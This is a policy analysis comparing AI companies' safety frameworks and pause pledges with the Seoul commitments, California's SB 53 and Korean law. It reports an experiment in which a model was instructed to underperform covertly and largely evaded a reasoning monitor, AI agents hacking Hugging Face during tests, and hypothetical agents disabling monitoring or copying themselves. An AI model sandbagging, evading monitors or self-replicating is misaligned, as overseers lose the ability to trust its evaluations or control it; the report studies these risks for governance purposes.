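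Relying on test scores also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly all for the previous model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance. The experiment measured what Astra can do when instructed and is not evidence that it cheated on its biology tests, but it weakens any framework that treats a low score as proof of safety.

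The most visible halt in training was a response to an incident rather than to a crossed threshold. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra had no part in the hack, but the pause covered some of its training, and OpenAI held back a larger run until 28 August. The company now wants an approach that goes beyond its current framework. That is reasonable, since an unreleased model did real damage during a test.

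### Why the pledges to pause weakened

In December 2025, METR reported that all four companies' frameworks included conditions for halting development. Seven months later, in July 2026, the AI Safety Index found that all four had retreated from their pledges to pause. Both findings can be true, because a company can keep a halting clause and add exceptions to it, or rewrite it a few months later.

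In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a full rewrite built around published safety goals and Risk Reports.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always kept the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The rewritten policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company has that freedom, though, and it gives outsiders much less to check than a promise to stop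 under stated conditions.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025).

Meta's thresholds also depend on what rivals release, because they ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. On a natural reading, a Meta model no longer meets that test once a rival releases one that gives the same help. OpenAI's biology threshold is less exposed to this problem because its baseline is fixed at the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's first level for weapons likewise uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Under these two definitions, a rival's release cannot make a dangerous model count as safe, although either company may still relax the safeguards it requires.

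A pledge to stop that makes an exception for competition may fail under the pressure it was meant to withstand, because every lab can justify continuing by pointing to the others. The argument for the exception still has some force. If the most careful lab stops while the others continue, the dangerous ability will probably arrive anyway, from a company that takes fewer precautions. The careful lab would also lose revenue and influence over the rules.

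OpenAI's conduct in August is evidence against the strongest version of the argument. It slowed its own training at what it called "great cost" and did not make the delay conditional on rivals doing the same. But a delay of several weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, and OpenAI released Astra less than a month after announcing that the model might be Critical. The episode shows that a leading lab can withstand a short delay, but the 2023 pledges promised more than that.

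It has also become harder to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Two weeks before its rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. The threshold, which Anthropic clarified in April, is a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which is hard to measure with a single test. A pledge to stop at a threshold is much less useful if staff cannot agree whether the model has crossed it.

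Smaller revisions have also changed Anthropic's standards. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In 2026, by contrast, it strengthened the policy by giving its trust the power to request outside reviews. Anthropic has published nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026, so any comparison of an Asian company against Anthropic's policy has to specify the version.

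### What the law now requires

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, now requires some of what the labs first did voluntarily. Large frontier developers must write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests whether a model has reached them, but the developer still chooses the thresholds. A company that ignores its own published rules may now be breaking the law, whereas nobody could enforce the promise it made at Seoul.

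This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they include. OpenAI now keeps two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the European Union, and its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also describes how OpenAI reports serious safety incidents to the authorities.

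In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and they can follow a code of practice to meet them. Companies that sign the code must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

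New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so labs that follow its terms before then are only preparing for it.

The legal duties are broader than the voluntary ones in some respects. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained. OpenAI's legal document does cover harmful manipulation, along with loss of control, though OpenAI describes much of that work as exploratory. But the legal document applies mainly to models OpenAI has released publicly, and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

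For Astra, this means OpenAI was largely complying with the law when it published thresholds and withheld the model until its risks were acceptable. Much of what it did earlier, such as pausing training and monitoring the model's internal use, seems to have been voluntary. The line between required and voluntary steps is not exact, because OpenAI's legal document also allows continued development only where the remaining risk is acceptable. But a US lab that only publishes a framework in 2026 is doing what California requires, and deserves less credit for it than Anthropic did in 2023.

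## Naver's and Samsung's frameworks checked against the Seoul text

Naver (2024) released its *AI Safety Framework* (ASF) on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after accepting the Seoul commitments and well before the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework. In July 2026 it published ASF 2.0, which has different risk categories and rules. Samsung has one framework, which covers AI that runs on consumer devices.

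### A timetable for loss of control

Unlike Meta's framework, Naver's 2024 framework covered both loss of control and misuse. Naver defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and stressed that this was far worse than the effects of today's automation. It defined misuse as using AI to develop biochemical weapons, or otherwise turning a system against its original purpose.

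For loss of control, Naver uses a "risk assessment scale" that mainly sets how often it reviews each of three levels of AI. "Hyperscale AI", the lowest level, has no review cycle. "Frontier AI" has the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist within a few years, and Naver aims to review it every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. "Future AI" does not exist yet, so Naver put off deciding how to review it.

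Performance is hard to express as one number, so Naver allows the computing power used in training as a proxy, because larger systems usually perform better.

Suppose Naver reviews a frontier model on 1 March, which makes the next regular review due on 1 June. By 1 May, the newest version has used eight times as much training compute as the reviewed version, which exceeds the sixfold threshold for an early review. If compute grew at a steady rate, it doubled about every 20 days and passed the threshold around 22 April. The review was due then, nearly six weeks early. If compute had grown only fivefold by 1 May and then stopped, the review could have waited until June.

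The example works because it uses compute. Ordinary test scores might never reach the trigger. A model that already answers 20 percent of a test correctly cannot improve sixfold, because that would require a score of 120 percent. LG reported a gain of more than 70 percent for K-EXAONE 2.5, but even that is only a factor of about 1.7. Compute, however, is a proxy that would miss gains in capability from better data, new tools or more time to reason, which can come with little extra training. Naver does not explain which measure counts if the two give different results, or which earlier version staff should use as the baseline.

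A more serious gap is that no result on Naver's scale obliges it to add a safeguard or stop. Reaching the sixfold mark only brings forward the date of an assessment, so the mark is not a threshold in the Seoul sense. OpenAI, by contrast, requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches its High or Critical level. Naver's framework also does not describe the tests for loss of control. Because the mark measures relative improvement, a weak model could reach it and still be harmless, while a much smaller improvement could make a strong model dangerous.

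It is also unclear whether the timetable has ever applied to anything. In the same document, Naver describes its Korean-language model, HyperCLOVA X, as "hyperscale", the framework's term for the level with no reviews. The word may only be a loose description of size, so it does not prove that Naver exempted the model, but the framework never assigns the model to a level.

### A matrix for misuse

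For misuse, staff ask whether the system has a general purpose or a special one, such as work with biochemical materials, and whether it has a low or high need for safety guardrails, which are technical and policy limits on what it will do. The answers lead to one of four outcomes.

| Purpose | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until Naver has added safety measures |
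| Special | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

Naver would normally release a chatbot that plans holidays and monitor it afterwards. If testers found that the chatbot could also explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, Naver would have to block that ability before releasing it. A program that helps chemists design new materials might go only to approved laboratories. If the same program could readily design nerve agents, the matrix would forbid its release because it would have both a special purpose and a high need for guardrails.

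That last cell is the closest Naver comes to the promise to halt in the Seoul text, but the surrounding text is less firm. Naver wrote that such cases may arise "in theory". In its press release about the framework, Naver said it would withhold systems that need extensive safety measures until it had reduced the risks, whatever their intended use. On that reading, "do not deploy" only delays release, as it does for a general-purpose system.

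Either reading is compatible with the Seoul text. The bigger difference is that Naver's rule covers only deployment, while the Seoul promise also covers development. Under its matrix, Naver could keep training the nerve-agent program and using it internally.

The matrix also depends on whether a model has a "high" need for guardrails, which Naver does not define. Staff from different teams are supposed to work out the probability of harm together, but the framework sets no threshold above which the need counts as high. Two careful reviewers could therefore put the same model in different columns, and an outsider could not tell which was right.

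### What ASF 2.0 protects

*NAVER ASF 2.0* (Naver, 2026) is dated 7 July 2026, and Naver presented it at a safety forum in Seoul the next day. The new framework starts from the people a service could hurt and what they could lose. It protects three groups: users, members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem", which Naver does not define but which presumably includes the businesses that depend on its platforms. It also names three values: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination.

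Combining the groups with the values gives nine kinds of risk. If a shopping agent buys a counterfeit, the user suffers an economic loss. If an AI search tool wrongly reports that a shop has closed, the loss falls on the ecosystem. An AI tool that unfairly rejects women's job applications discriminates against members of society, including some who may never have used Naver.

The published taxonomy has these nine labels but doesn't list specific harms under each. One label is hard to interpret because Naver does not explain what threatening the life or physical safety of an ecosystem would mean. Naver's staff seem to work with something more detailed. 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) reported in September that the company had distinguished 110 risks and carried out 10,000 checks.

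Naver uses a second tool, the AI Impact Assessment Matrix, to decide how much care a service needs. Naver first checks whether the service belongs to a "special domain", where it would count as high-impact AI under South Korea's AI Basic Act. If it does, and its possible impact is high, Naver assesses that impact before launch and keeps evaluating the service afterwards. If the impact is low, Naver still sets up suitable safety measures in advance.

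Outside the special domains, the scope of use matters more. A service that people can use for many purposes needs safety measures that anticipate those uses. Naver's search assistant, AI Tab, presumably belongs in this group, since its users can ask about almost anything. A narrow, low-impact service, perhaps a weather summary tool, needs basic measures before launch, and Naver fixes further problems as they appear.

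Naver applies all this through a review process, CHEC 2.0 (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations). The original 2022 version covered ethics, and the new one adds safety. From the planning stage, a service team works with Naver's AI Safety Center to identify risks, estimate their impact, and test whether the service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate answers. Naver then decides whether the service meets its safety standards. After launch, Naver can add risks to the taxonomy in response to complaints and new evaluations.

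Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reported that Naver had used CHEC 2.0 on AI Tab from its design to its launch in June. That is a good sign, because the process had already covered a major product by the time Naver published it. But ASF 2.0 does not include the safety standards themselves or explain what happens to a service that fails them.

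### The two texts compared

| Subject | ASF, 2024 | ASF 2.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems, from development to deployment | AI services, including the models they combine |
| Loss of control | Severe disempowerment of humanity | No such category |
| Misuse | Names biochemical weapons | Reworks misuse into service risks and names no weapon |
| Regular review | Every three months for frontier AI | Continuing evaluation, with no fixed interval |
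| Early review | After a sixfold rise in performance | No such trigger |
| Strictest outcome | Do not deploy | Impact assessment before launch, then more evaluation |
| Information for users | Guides to using AI | Explanations, and notices where AI output could mislead |
| Public reporting | No regular report | Regular progress reports |

The most important difference is in the strictest outcome. Under the 2024 matrix, the program that could design nerve agents cannot be released. Under ASF 2.0, the most demanding cell requires an assessment before launch and further evaluation after it, both of which presuppose a launch. Naver can still cancel a dangerous service, but the new text contains no promise to do so.

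Naver's newer framework keeps a version of the 2024 misuse category but has no equivalent for loss of control. Naver explained that it had refined the misuse risks and reclassified them as risks that can arise in services, so a weapon made with a model's help would still count as a threat to the life and physical safety of members of society. The nearest passage on loss of control comes at the end, where Naver notes that AI agents now reason and act autonomously within limits that users set, and promises to examine risks that need a new definition. The original framework had a rule on loss of control, which Naver left out of the newer version as it was introducing agents.

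Services are also less new to the framework than they appear. In the Korean version of its first framework, Naver (2024) defined "AI systems" as including both models and services, so the old rules already covered services, at least on paper. Naver did not need to remove any of those rules to cover services.

According to the copy in AGORA, the Seoul text lets a signatory change its approach if it publicly explains why. Naver gave three reasons: it is putting AI into more of its services, those services increasingly combine several models, and the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its policy lead, Song Dae-seop, told the forum that the problem had grown from making one model safe to running services for tens of millions of people. These are good reasons to examine services more closely, and a combination of harmless models can create a risk that none of them has alone. But they do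 not explain why Naver had to drop the quarterly review or the ban on deployment.

### Whether the 2024 rules still apply

The omissions would matter less if both frameworks were in force, with the first governing models and the second governing services. There is some evidence for this. The copy of the 2024 framework on Naver's corporate site lists the AI Safety Center as its manager, and Naver only created that centre in March 2026, so someone edited the document after that and left it online with no notice of withdrawal. Its scale and matrix match the version Naver (2024) posted on its AI site in August 2024.

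The evidence that ASF 2.0 replaced the first framework is stronger. Naver now calls that framework "ASF Beta", and a beta is a trial version of software that a finished version normally replaces. Lee described ASF 2.0 as an update of the 2024 text. 박 (2026) reported in *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개* that Naver had split its single performance-based standard into context, use case and impact. The sixfold trigger was a performance standard, so Naver probably dropped it. The edited copy still assigns the discussion of risks to the Future AI Center, which does not appear in ASF 2.0, so the edit seems to have been superficial.

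The 2024 text is probably an old version that Naver has left online, but Naver could confirm or deny this in one sentence. It could also publish the result of a quarterly review. If the timetable had applied from June 2024, nine reviews would have been due by September 2026.

The Korean press has mostly treated ASF 2.0 as an expansion. Neither Lee nor 박 mentioned the missing category. 유선희 (2026) wrote in October, in *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로*, that Naver and Kakao were widening their safety work in the same direction as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That fairly describes the move towards services and agents. On severe risks, however, the two US labs still have thresholds for dangerous abilities, while Naver's newer document has none.

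METR counted Naver among the twelve signatories with frameworks before ASF 2.0 existed, and noted that listing a framework did not mean endorsing its content. If the 2024 text no longer applies, Naver's place among the twelve depends on a framework that does not focus on severe risks.

### Samsung's on-device framework

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and consists of two processes and four supporting components.

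The first process is data and model governance. Staff first plan what data they need and assess its risks and quality, then monitor how they collect, verify and register it. They use data cards to keep track of each registered dataset. If developers were training a voice assistant mostly on recordings of adults, for example, a good card would help them notice that the assistant might misunderstand children. Samsung also uses a checklist of safety principles, model cards, and an assessment of fairness, transparency and accountability.

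The second process is safety evaluation and red teaming. Samsung tests each model on public benchmarks for problems such as toxicity, bias and false answers, and compares the results with those of other models. Its red team then attacks the model. If the testers find a weakness, the developers consider remedies such as retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and the evaluators plan another test.

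Choosing a safer model is the measure in Samsung's document closest to a halt. It could keep an unsafe model off millions of phones. But Samsung does not state how bad a result must be before developers have to choose a different model, and retraining or another remedy may be enough.

Samsung's framework has four components, which the company describes in a sentence or two each. The models and systems component includes periodic checks throughout a model's life, the data platform covers secure handling of data, the tools provide technical resources for monitoring and evaluation, and AI governance consists of internal policies. An AI Strategy Team manages the work and updates the processes when laws change.

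Samsung's framework does not mention weapons or the loss of human control. The malicious attacks it discusses are attacks on Samsung's own models. A framework for severe risks also has to cover attacks that a model could help someone carry out against others. A phone assistant could resist every attempt to steal its user's data and still give a criminal useful advice on breaking into a company's network.

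A newer Samsung web page, *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, comes slightly closer. The page, updated on 26 June 2026, lists "dangerous information" among the main risks that Samsung tests for. That could cover instructions for making a weapon, but Samsung gives no example and no level at which the information would be too dangerous.

The same page presents the framework as part of how Samsung fulfilled the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which did not require one. It mentions Samsung's part in the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, but not the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which did require a framework and which the UK government said Samsung Electronics had accepted.

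The omission may be an honest mistake, since the two promises came a day apart. Follow-up in Korea may have added to the confusion. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*, six companies, including Samsung and Naver, later described at a joint event how they were carrying out the Business Pledge. A company that had to report on only one promise could easily come to treat it as the only one. Whatever the cause, someone who relied on Samsung's page would not learn that the company had also agreed to set thresholds and, in the extreme case, to stop.

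### The checklist applied

The table applies the twelve questions from the Seoul text to each document. "Promised" means that the company has committed in writing to do something, not that it has done it for a particular model.

| Question | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework focused on severe risks | Yes | No, though it covers threats to life | No |
| 2. Published by 10 February 2025 | Yes | No, July 2026 | No severe-risk framework; announced this one in February 2025 |
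| 3. Severe risks assessed before deployment | Promised | Only as part of general service risks | No, general safety only |
| 4. Severe risks assessed before or during training | Promised in general terms | Not specified | No, general safety only |
| 5. Clear thresholds for intolerable risk | No | No | No |
| 6. Reasons and examples for thresholds | One example, no reasons | No | No |
| 7. Safeguards, including security for weights | Access limits and guardrails; nothing on weights | General measures; nothing on weights | Retraining or a safer model; nothing on weights |
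| 8. Promise not to develop or deploy | Deployment only | No | No |
| 9. Checks that safeguards still work | Promised | Promised | Promised |
| 10. Responsibility and resources | Names bodies; resources not stated | Names bodies; resources not stated | Names a team; resources not stated |
| 11. Public reporting on progress | No | Promised | No |
| 12. Role of outsiders in assessing risk | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | No |

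Some of these answers are borderline. Naver's 2026 framework could be marked "partly" on the first question, because threats to life and physical safety include catastrophes. The table has "no" because the framework treats an unsafe product recommendation in the same kind of way as a mass-casualty weapon. On the fourth question, the 2024 text includes a promise to assess risks "at all stages" from development onwards, but it doesn't describe any test during training.

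None of the three documents sets a usable risk threshold, which makes the other promises harder to check. For instance, Naver can monitor its safeguards after launch, but outsiders cannot tell how much remaining risk it would accept.

ASF 2.0 is more open than its predecessor. Naver promised regular reports, and *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (정, 2026) covered the publication of an AI Safety Progress Report in September with examples of how the company had applied the framework to its services. Naver also promises to consult independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions. In 2024 it had described research with universities, user feedback and a public red-teaming event, but no such role for independent experts.

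An outside body has also examined part of this system. AI Tab was certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to 박 (2026), in *네이버 'AI탭', 경영시스템 국제표준 ISO·IEC 42001 획득*. Samsung's home appliance business obtained the same certification in 2023, but that certificate does not cover Samsung's phones. Certification is better evidence than a company's own description of its procedures, but the standard concerns how an organisation manages AI, so AI Tab's certificate does not show whether the models behind it could help someone plan an attack.

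### How well the companies' defence holds up

The Seoul text supports Naver's case for looking at services. The commitments apply to "models or systems", and under them companies should consider the context of deployment and may base thresholds on it. The same model carries different risks when it recommends shoes and when it answers medical questions. Naver could therefore have written a valid threshold for a service. For example, it could have barred any agent from making payments if testers can get the agent to exceed the user's spending limit in more than one attempt in a thousand. Overspending would not be a severe enough risk for the Seoul commitments, but the example shows that a company can focus on services and still set a clear limit.

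The argument is weaker for harms that do not need a service. Thieves can steal a model's weights before a company launches anything. A model can also do damage during internal tests, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face. When Naver releases the weights of a SEED model, other people build the services. Naver can review the model before release, but it cannot track every copy afterwards. ASF 2.0 mentions teams that develop models, and Naver describes safety as a continuous flow from model to service, so models are not entirely outside the framework, but it has no rules specifically for them.

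Samsung's argument that small phone models pose different risks is a reasonable basis for different tests. But Samsung may see much less of what people do with a model on their phones than it would if the model ran on its own servers, where it could watch for suspicious requests and block accounts. Seeing less is good for privacy, but it makes testing before release more important.

The argument also covers only part of what Samsung does. Samsung Electronics signed the commitments for the whole company, not just its phone business, and it built Gauss for its staff as well as its devices. The framework does not specify which rules apply to a larger Gauss model that employees use. Samsung could close most of the gap with a page of text. It could promise to test each new Gauss model on questions about dangerous biology and hacking, name the score that would prompt a fuller investigation, and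 commit to withholding any model it could not make safe.

The signed text best supports the defence that neither company leads the frontier, though this is a better excuse for lacking a test than for lacking a framework. Naver also weakened its own case in 2024 by choosing a wider definition of frontier AI that included capabilities expected within the next few years.

Naver's cybersecurity project with LG makes both of Naver's defences harder to sustain. The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reported the consortium's selection in September. The consortium is making two models, each with about 700 billion parameters. *Naver AI Is Defensive, LG Corp. AI Is Offensive* (Han, 2026) described plans to use 4,000 graphics processors and 830 terabytes of security data, and to let smaller security companies build on the results.

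Naver's model is for defence and LG's is for attack. The partners will train them on the same data in different ways and test each against the other to improve both, according to 박 (2026), in *네이버-LG, 18일 보안 특화 AI 개발 착수…“세계 1위 도전”*. They want to reach the highest level in the world. There are good reasons to build an attack model, because defenders need to find weaknesses before criminals do. But its danger comes mainly from its abilities, so a stolen copy would be dangerous even if the official service were flawless.

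It is unclear whether the Seoul commitments would cover these models. The partners are specialising general-purpose systems, but the commitments' definition of frontier AI requires a model that can handle a wide variety of tasks. A company could therefore build one of the world's best hacking models and argue that it was too specialised to count. LG, which is responsible for the attacking model, never accepted the commitments.

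Naver's 2024 matrix would handle the project better than the Seoul definition does. A model built to attack has a special purpose, so Naver would have to limit it to authorised users or, if the need for guardrails was high, not deploy it. Under ASF 2.0, reviewers would first decide whether the service was high-impact AI under Korean law, and even the strictest outcome would be only an impact assessment and continued evaluation.

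## What LG, Kakao, Alibaba and Baidu publish

LG, Kakao, Alibaba and Baidu never accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so they did not promise to publish a framework for severe risks. Alibaba and Baidu have signed a Chinese industry pledge that resembles those commitments. LG has a long list of harms and a review process for research projects, and Kakao has a rule about which models it may release. The main thing to look for in these documents is a test result that would stop a release.

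### LG's list of 226 risks

LG AI Research built its risk taxonomy, the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy (K-AUT), because it thought international standards could miss the laws, history and culture of non-Western countries. K-AUT has 226 categories in four domains.

| Domain | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Human Values | 55 | Incitement to violence, help with suicide, biological weapons |
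| Social Safety | 75 | Disinformation, fraud, hacking, chemical and nuclear weapons |
| Korean Sensitivity | 60 | Regional prejudice, exploitation of exam stress, denial of wartime sexual slavery |
| Future Risk | 36 | Collusion between AI agents, evasion of human oversight, self-replication |

Each category has five criteria, and a response that violates any of them counts as inappropriate. LG's appendix describes each category in a line but does not list the criteria. As a hypothetical example, one criterion might forbid naming the ingredients of an explosive. A response that named them but refused to give the quantities would then fail, even if it met the other four criteria. If the criteria were averaged, the same response might score 80 percent.

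The rule makes it hard to excuse a partly dangerous answer, but it doesn't account for severity. K-AUT has a category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others for traffic offences and ridicule of Confucian values. LG's safety test has 2,260 items, with at least ten for each of the 226 categories, so each category must have exactly ten. Four categories cover hazardous substances, biological hazards or weapons of mass destruction. If the score is a plain pass rate, a model could fail all 40 of those items and still score 98.2, higher than K-EXAONE's 96.1.

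The number of categories is also a poor measure of how thorough the list is. "Biased Political Expression" appears twice in the Korean domain with the same description, and LG's total of 60 includes both entries. Two of the future risks concern the misuse of brain-computer interfaces.

The Korean domain is the most original part of the taxonomy. A safety test written in California is unlikely to check whether a model stirs up hostility between the Yeongnam and Honam regions, or whether it reveals personal details that could endanger a North Korean defector. Some of the other categories are harder to defend as matters of safety. For example, LG counts it as a risk if a model presents immediately ending the alliance with the United States as the only solution. A one-sided answer on that subject can mislead people, but a total that combines such answers with weapons instructions is hard to interpret.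 Digital Today reported in February 2026 that LG had designed the Korean domain so that other countries could replace it with their own risks.

### How LG treats loss of control

LG names loss of control as an example of a future risk, though Naver dropped it from its newer framework. LG's relevant categories include AI agents that collude, exceed their authority or extend their own abilities without permission. Another category covers attempts to disable the safety mechanisms of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

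Some of these descriptions are about misuse. For example, the category on human oversight covers AI systems "being used to" get around monitoring. If a criminal asks a model how to switch off a company's monitoring software, a refusal may be enough to prevent harm. But a model might also switch off the software by itself because the software is slowing down a task. There would be no request to refuse, so developers would have to limit what the model can access and test how it behaves when it has tools and a goal.

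LG's method works better for testing how a model answers requests than how it acts, because testers apply the criteria to the model's responses. They can ask how an agent might hide a copy of itself and check that the model declines to explain. The same model might still copy itself if it had access to a server and doing so made a task easier to finish. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did damage through their actions, which a test of their answers could easily have failed to predict.

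LG's description of K-AUT does not tie any category or score to a decision to withhold a model. LG could turn one of these categories into a threshold by adding a number and a consequence. For example, it could deny a model network access if the model tried to copy itself in more than one of a thousand trials.

### LG's review of research projects

LG's other main tool, the AI Ethical Impact Assessment, examines how teams build their systems. LG has applied it to all of the institute's research projects since 2024, according to LG AI Research's *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust*. The assessment has five stages:

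1. The team describes the project and makes a first estimate of its risks.
2. It turns its concerns into specific scenarios.
3. It chooses a remedy for each one.
4. It ranks the remedies from P0, the highest priority, to P3, which is optional, and gives each a deadline and a person responsible.
5. At the end of the project, LG checks whether the team carried out each remedy.

Copyright, for example, accounted for 13 percent of the risks LG found in 2025. A team might want to train a model on a public dataset whose licence seems to allow commercial use, but the dataset could contain text whose owners never agreed to this. The team can trace the data to its origin with EXAONE Nexus, an AI agent that LG built for the purpose. Nexus follows links and reads papers until it finds no further sources. It then grades the dataset on 18 indicators of legal risk, and lawyers make the final judgement.

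LG used its Nexus tool to check 2,852 datasets with apparently permissive licences and concluded that only 605 were fit for commercial training. LG filters out risky data before training a model. By LG's own measure, Nexus traced data with 81 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for human lawyers, so it still makes many mistakes.

LG found 219 risks in 2025, an average of fewer than four per project. The counts below are calculated from the percentages LG published.

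| Area | Risks found | Remedy carried out | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 112 | 19 |
| Systems | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| Models | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Stakeholders | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 219 | 180 | 39 |

The completion rate was 82 percent, up from 81 percent the year before. LG said that most of the remaining remedies belonged to postponed projects or had moved to a later phase, and that it had linked them to future projects. It did not report how many of the 39 had the highest priority, P0, or whether teams must complete all P0 remedies before finishing a project, which would be a simple release condition.

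The assessment found very few misuse risks. LG lists misuse by users as an example of a system risk, but most of the system risks found concerned unclear roles and responsibilities. The remaining system risks, including misuse, made up only about nine of the 219 risks. K-AUT covers misuse at length, so the count is probably low because teams reviewing their own projects tend to notice problems with data, licences and responsibilities. A team that trains a general-purpose model does not plan for it to help anyone grow a pathogen, so that ability may not be apparent from a description of the project.

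LG planned to reorganise the assessment around risk and impact from 2026. That could direct more attention to severe harms, especially if LG publishes what a team must do at each level.

### Kakao's release rule

Kakao goes further than LG by publishing a condition for release as part of the Kakao AI Safety Initiative (Kakao ASI), which it announced in October 2024. The initiative applies from a system's design to its updates after launch, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*.

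In its annual environmental, social and governance report, Kakao (2025) divided AI risks into four types: incomplete or inaccurate results ("model limitations"), unpredictable behaviour as AI becomes more advanced ("model autonomy"), deliberate misuse ("malicious use") and harm that people cause through carelessness ("negligence").

Kakao uses safety tests and red teaming to rate each risk as low, moderate or high. If the rating is high, developers have to retrain the model or add controls. Kakao releases the model only if a new assessment puts the risk at moderate or lower, and the chief executive gives the final approval.

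Suppose testers rate the risk from a new Kanana model as high because it writes very convincing messages for scammers who pretend to be a victim's daughter. The developers then train the model to recognise such requests. If the next test still produces a high rating, Kakao's rule forbids the release. Neither Samsung's framework nor Naver's ASF 2.0 has an equivalent rule, although both companies accepted the Seoul commitments and Kakao did not.

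However, Kakao does not explain what separates a moderate risk from a high one, so two assessors could follow the rule and rate the scam messages differently. One might call them high-risk because they fooled some testers, while the other might call them moderate because scammers already write good messages without AI. The definitions of the four types also do not mention weapons or cyberattacks. "Malicious use" is broad enough to include them, but Kakao has published no example to show staff how much help with an attack would be too much.

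Kakao lets developers lower a rating by adding controls, which could include a guard model such as its own Kanana Safeguard. This may work well inside KakaoTalk, where Kakao runs both models. But anyone who downloads an open-weight Kanana model can run it without the guard, so a moderate rating for the KakaoTalk version might be too low for the downloaded one. Kakao does not say whether it rates the two versions separately.

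Kakao also has lighter rules for AI services that only its staff use. The teams behind them must make the changes that its AI safety department requires, but they don't need the completed checklist or the approval from a company-wide risk committee that public services need. The lighter rules make sense for a tool that summarises meetings, but less sense for a capable coding agent with access to the company's network, which could do damage even if no customer ever used it.

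The checklist covers planning, data, model development and operation. Teams use it to check that they have considered seven items, including bias and transparency, according to Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework*. The items come from ten principles that Kakao shares with its affiliates. Kakao added the principle on users' autonomy in 2024 out of concern that people could become too dependent on AI.

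In 2025 Kakao developed a separate checklist for protecting children, which draws on UNICEF's work and South Korean standards for youth protection, according to Digital Today's *Kakao publishes 2025 technology ethics report practicing technology for people* (2025). That November, Kakao (2025) described AssurAI, a dataset of 11,480 entries for testing generative AI in a Korean setting. It built the dataset with a university and a telecommunications association and released it publicly. The checklist and dataset help staff find problems, but Kakao still needs a definition of "high" to decide which problems should delay a launch.

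Kakao already publishes detailed results on other kinds of safety. Twice a year it reports on phishing and other threats in KakaoTalk, which had about 49 million monthly users in South Korea at the end of 2024. Kakao disclosed that people had blocked 36,631 accounts and reported 15,875 through a tool that warns them when an account may be impersonating someone. A similar report on AI could give the number of models with a high rating, the reasons for those ratings, and how many of the models Kakao released after making changes.

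The release rule comes from a report published in July 2025. The next annual report came out in June 2026. *Kakao Publishes Sustainability Report* (Lee, 2026) names Kanana Safeguard as Kakao's main achievement in AI safety and does not mention the release rule. This omission is weak evidence either way about whether Kakao has changed the rule.

### Alibaba's two safety teams

The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at Alibaba's cloud division. It said the Qwen team works on the safety of the models and Alibaba's security team adds a second layer.

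That arrangement could work well for services that Alibaba runs itself. The Qwen team can train a model to refuse help with malicious software, for example, while the security team watches for accounts that keep asking for it. But the security team cannot watch downloaded copies of open-weight Qwen models, so those copies have only the safeguards built into them.

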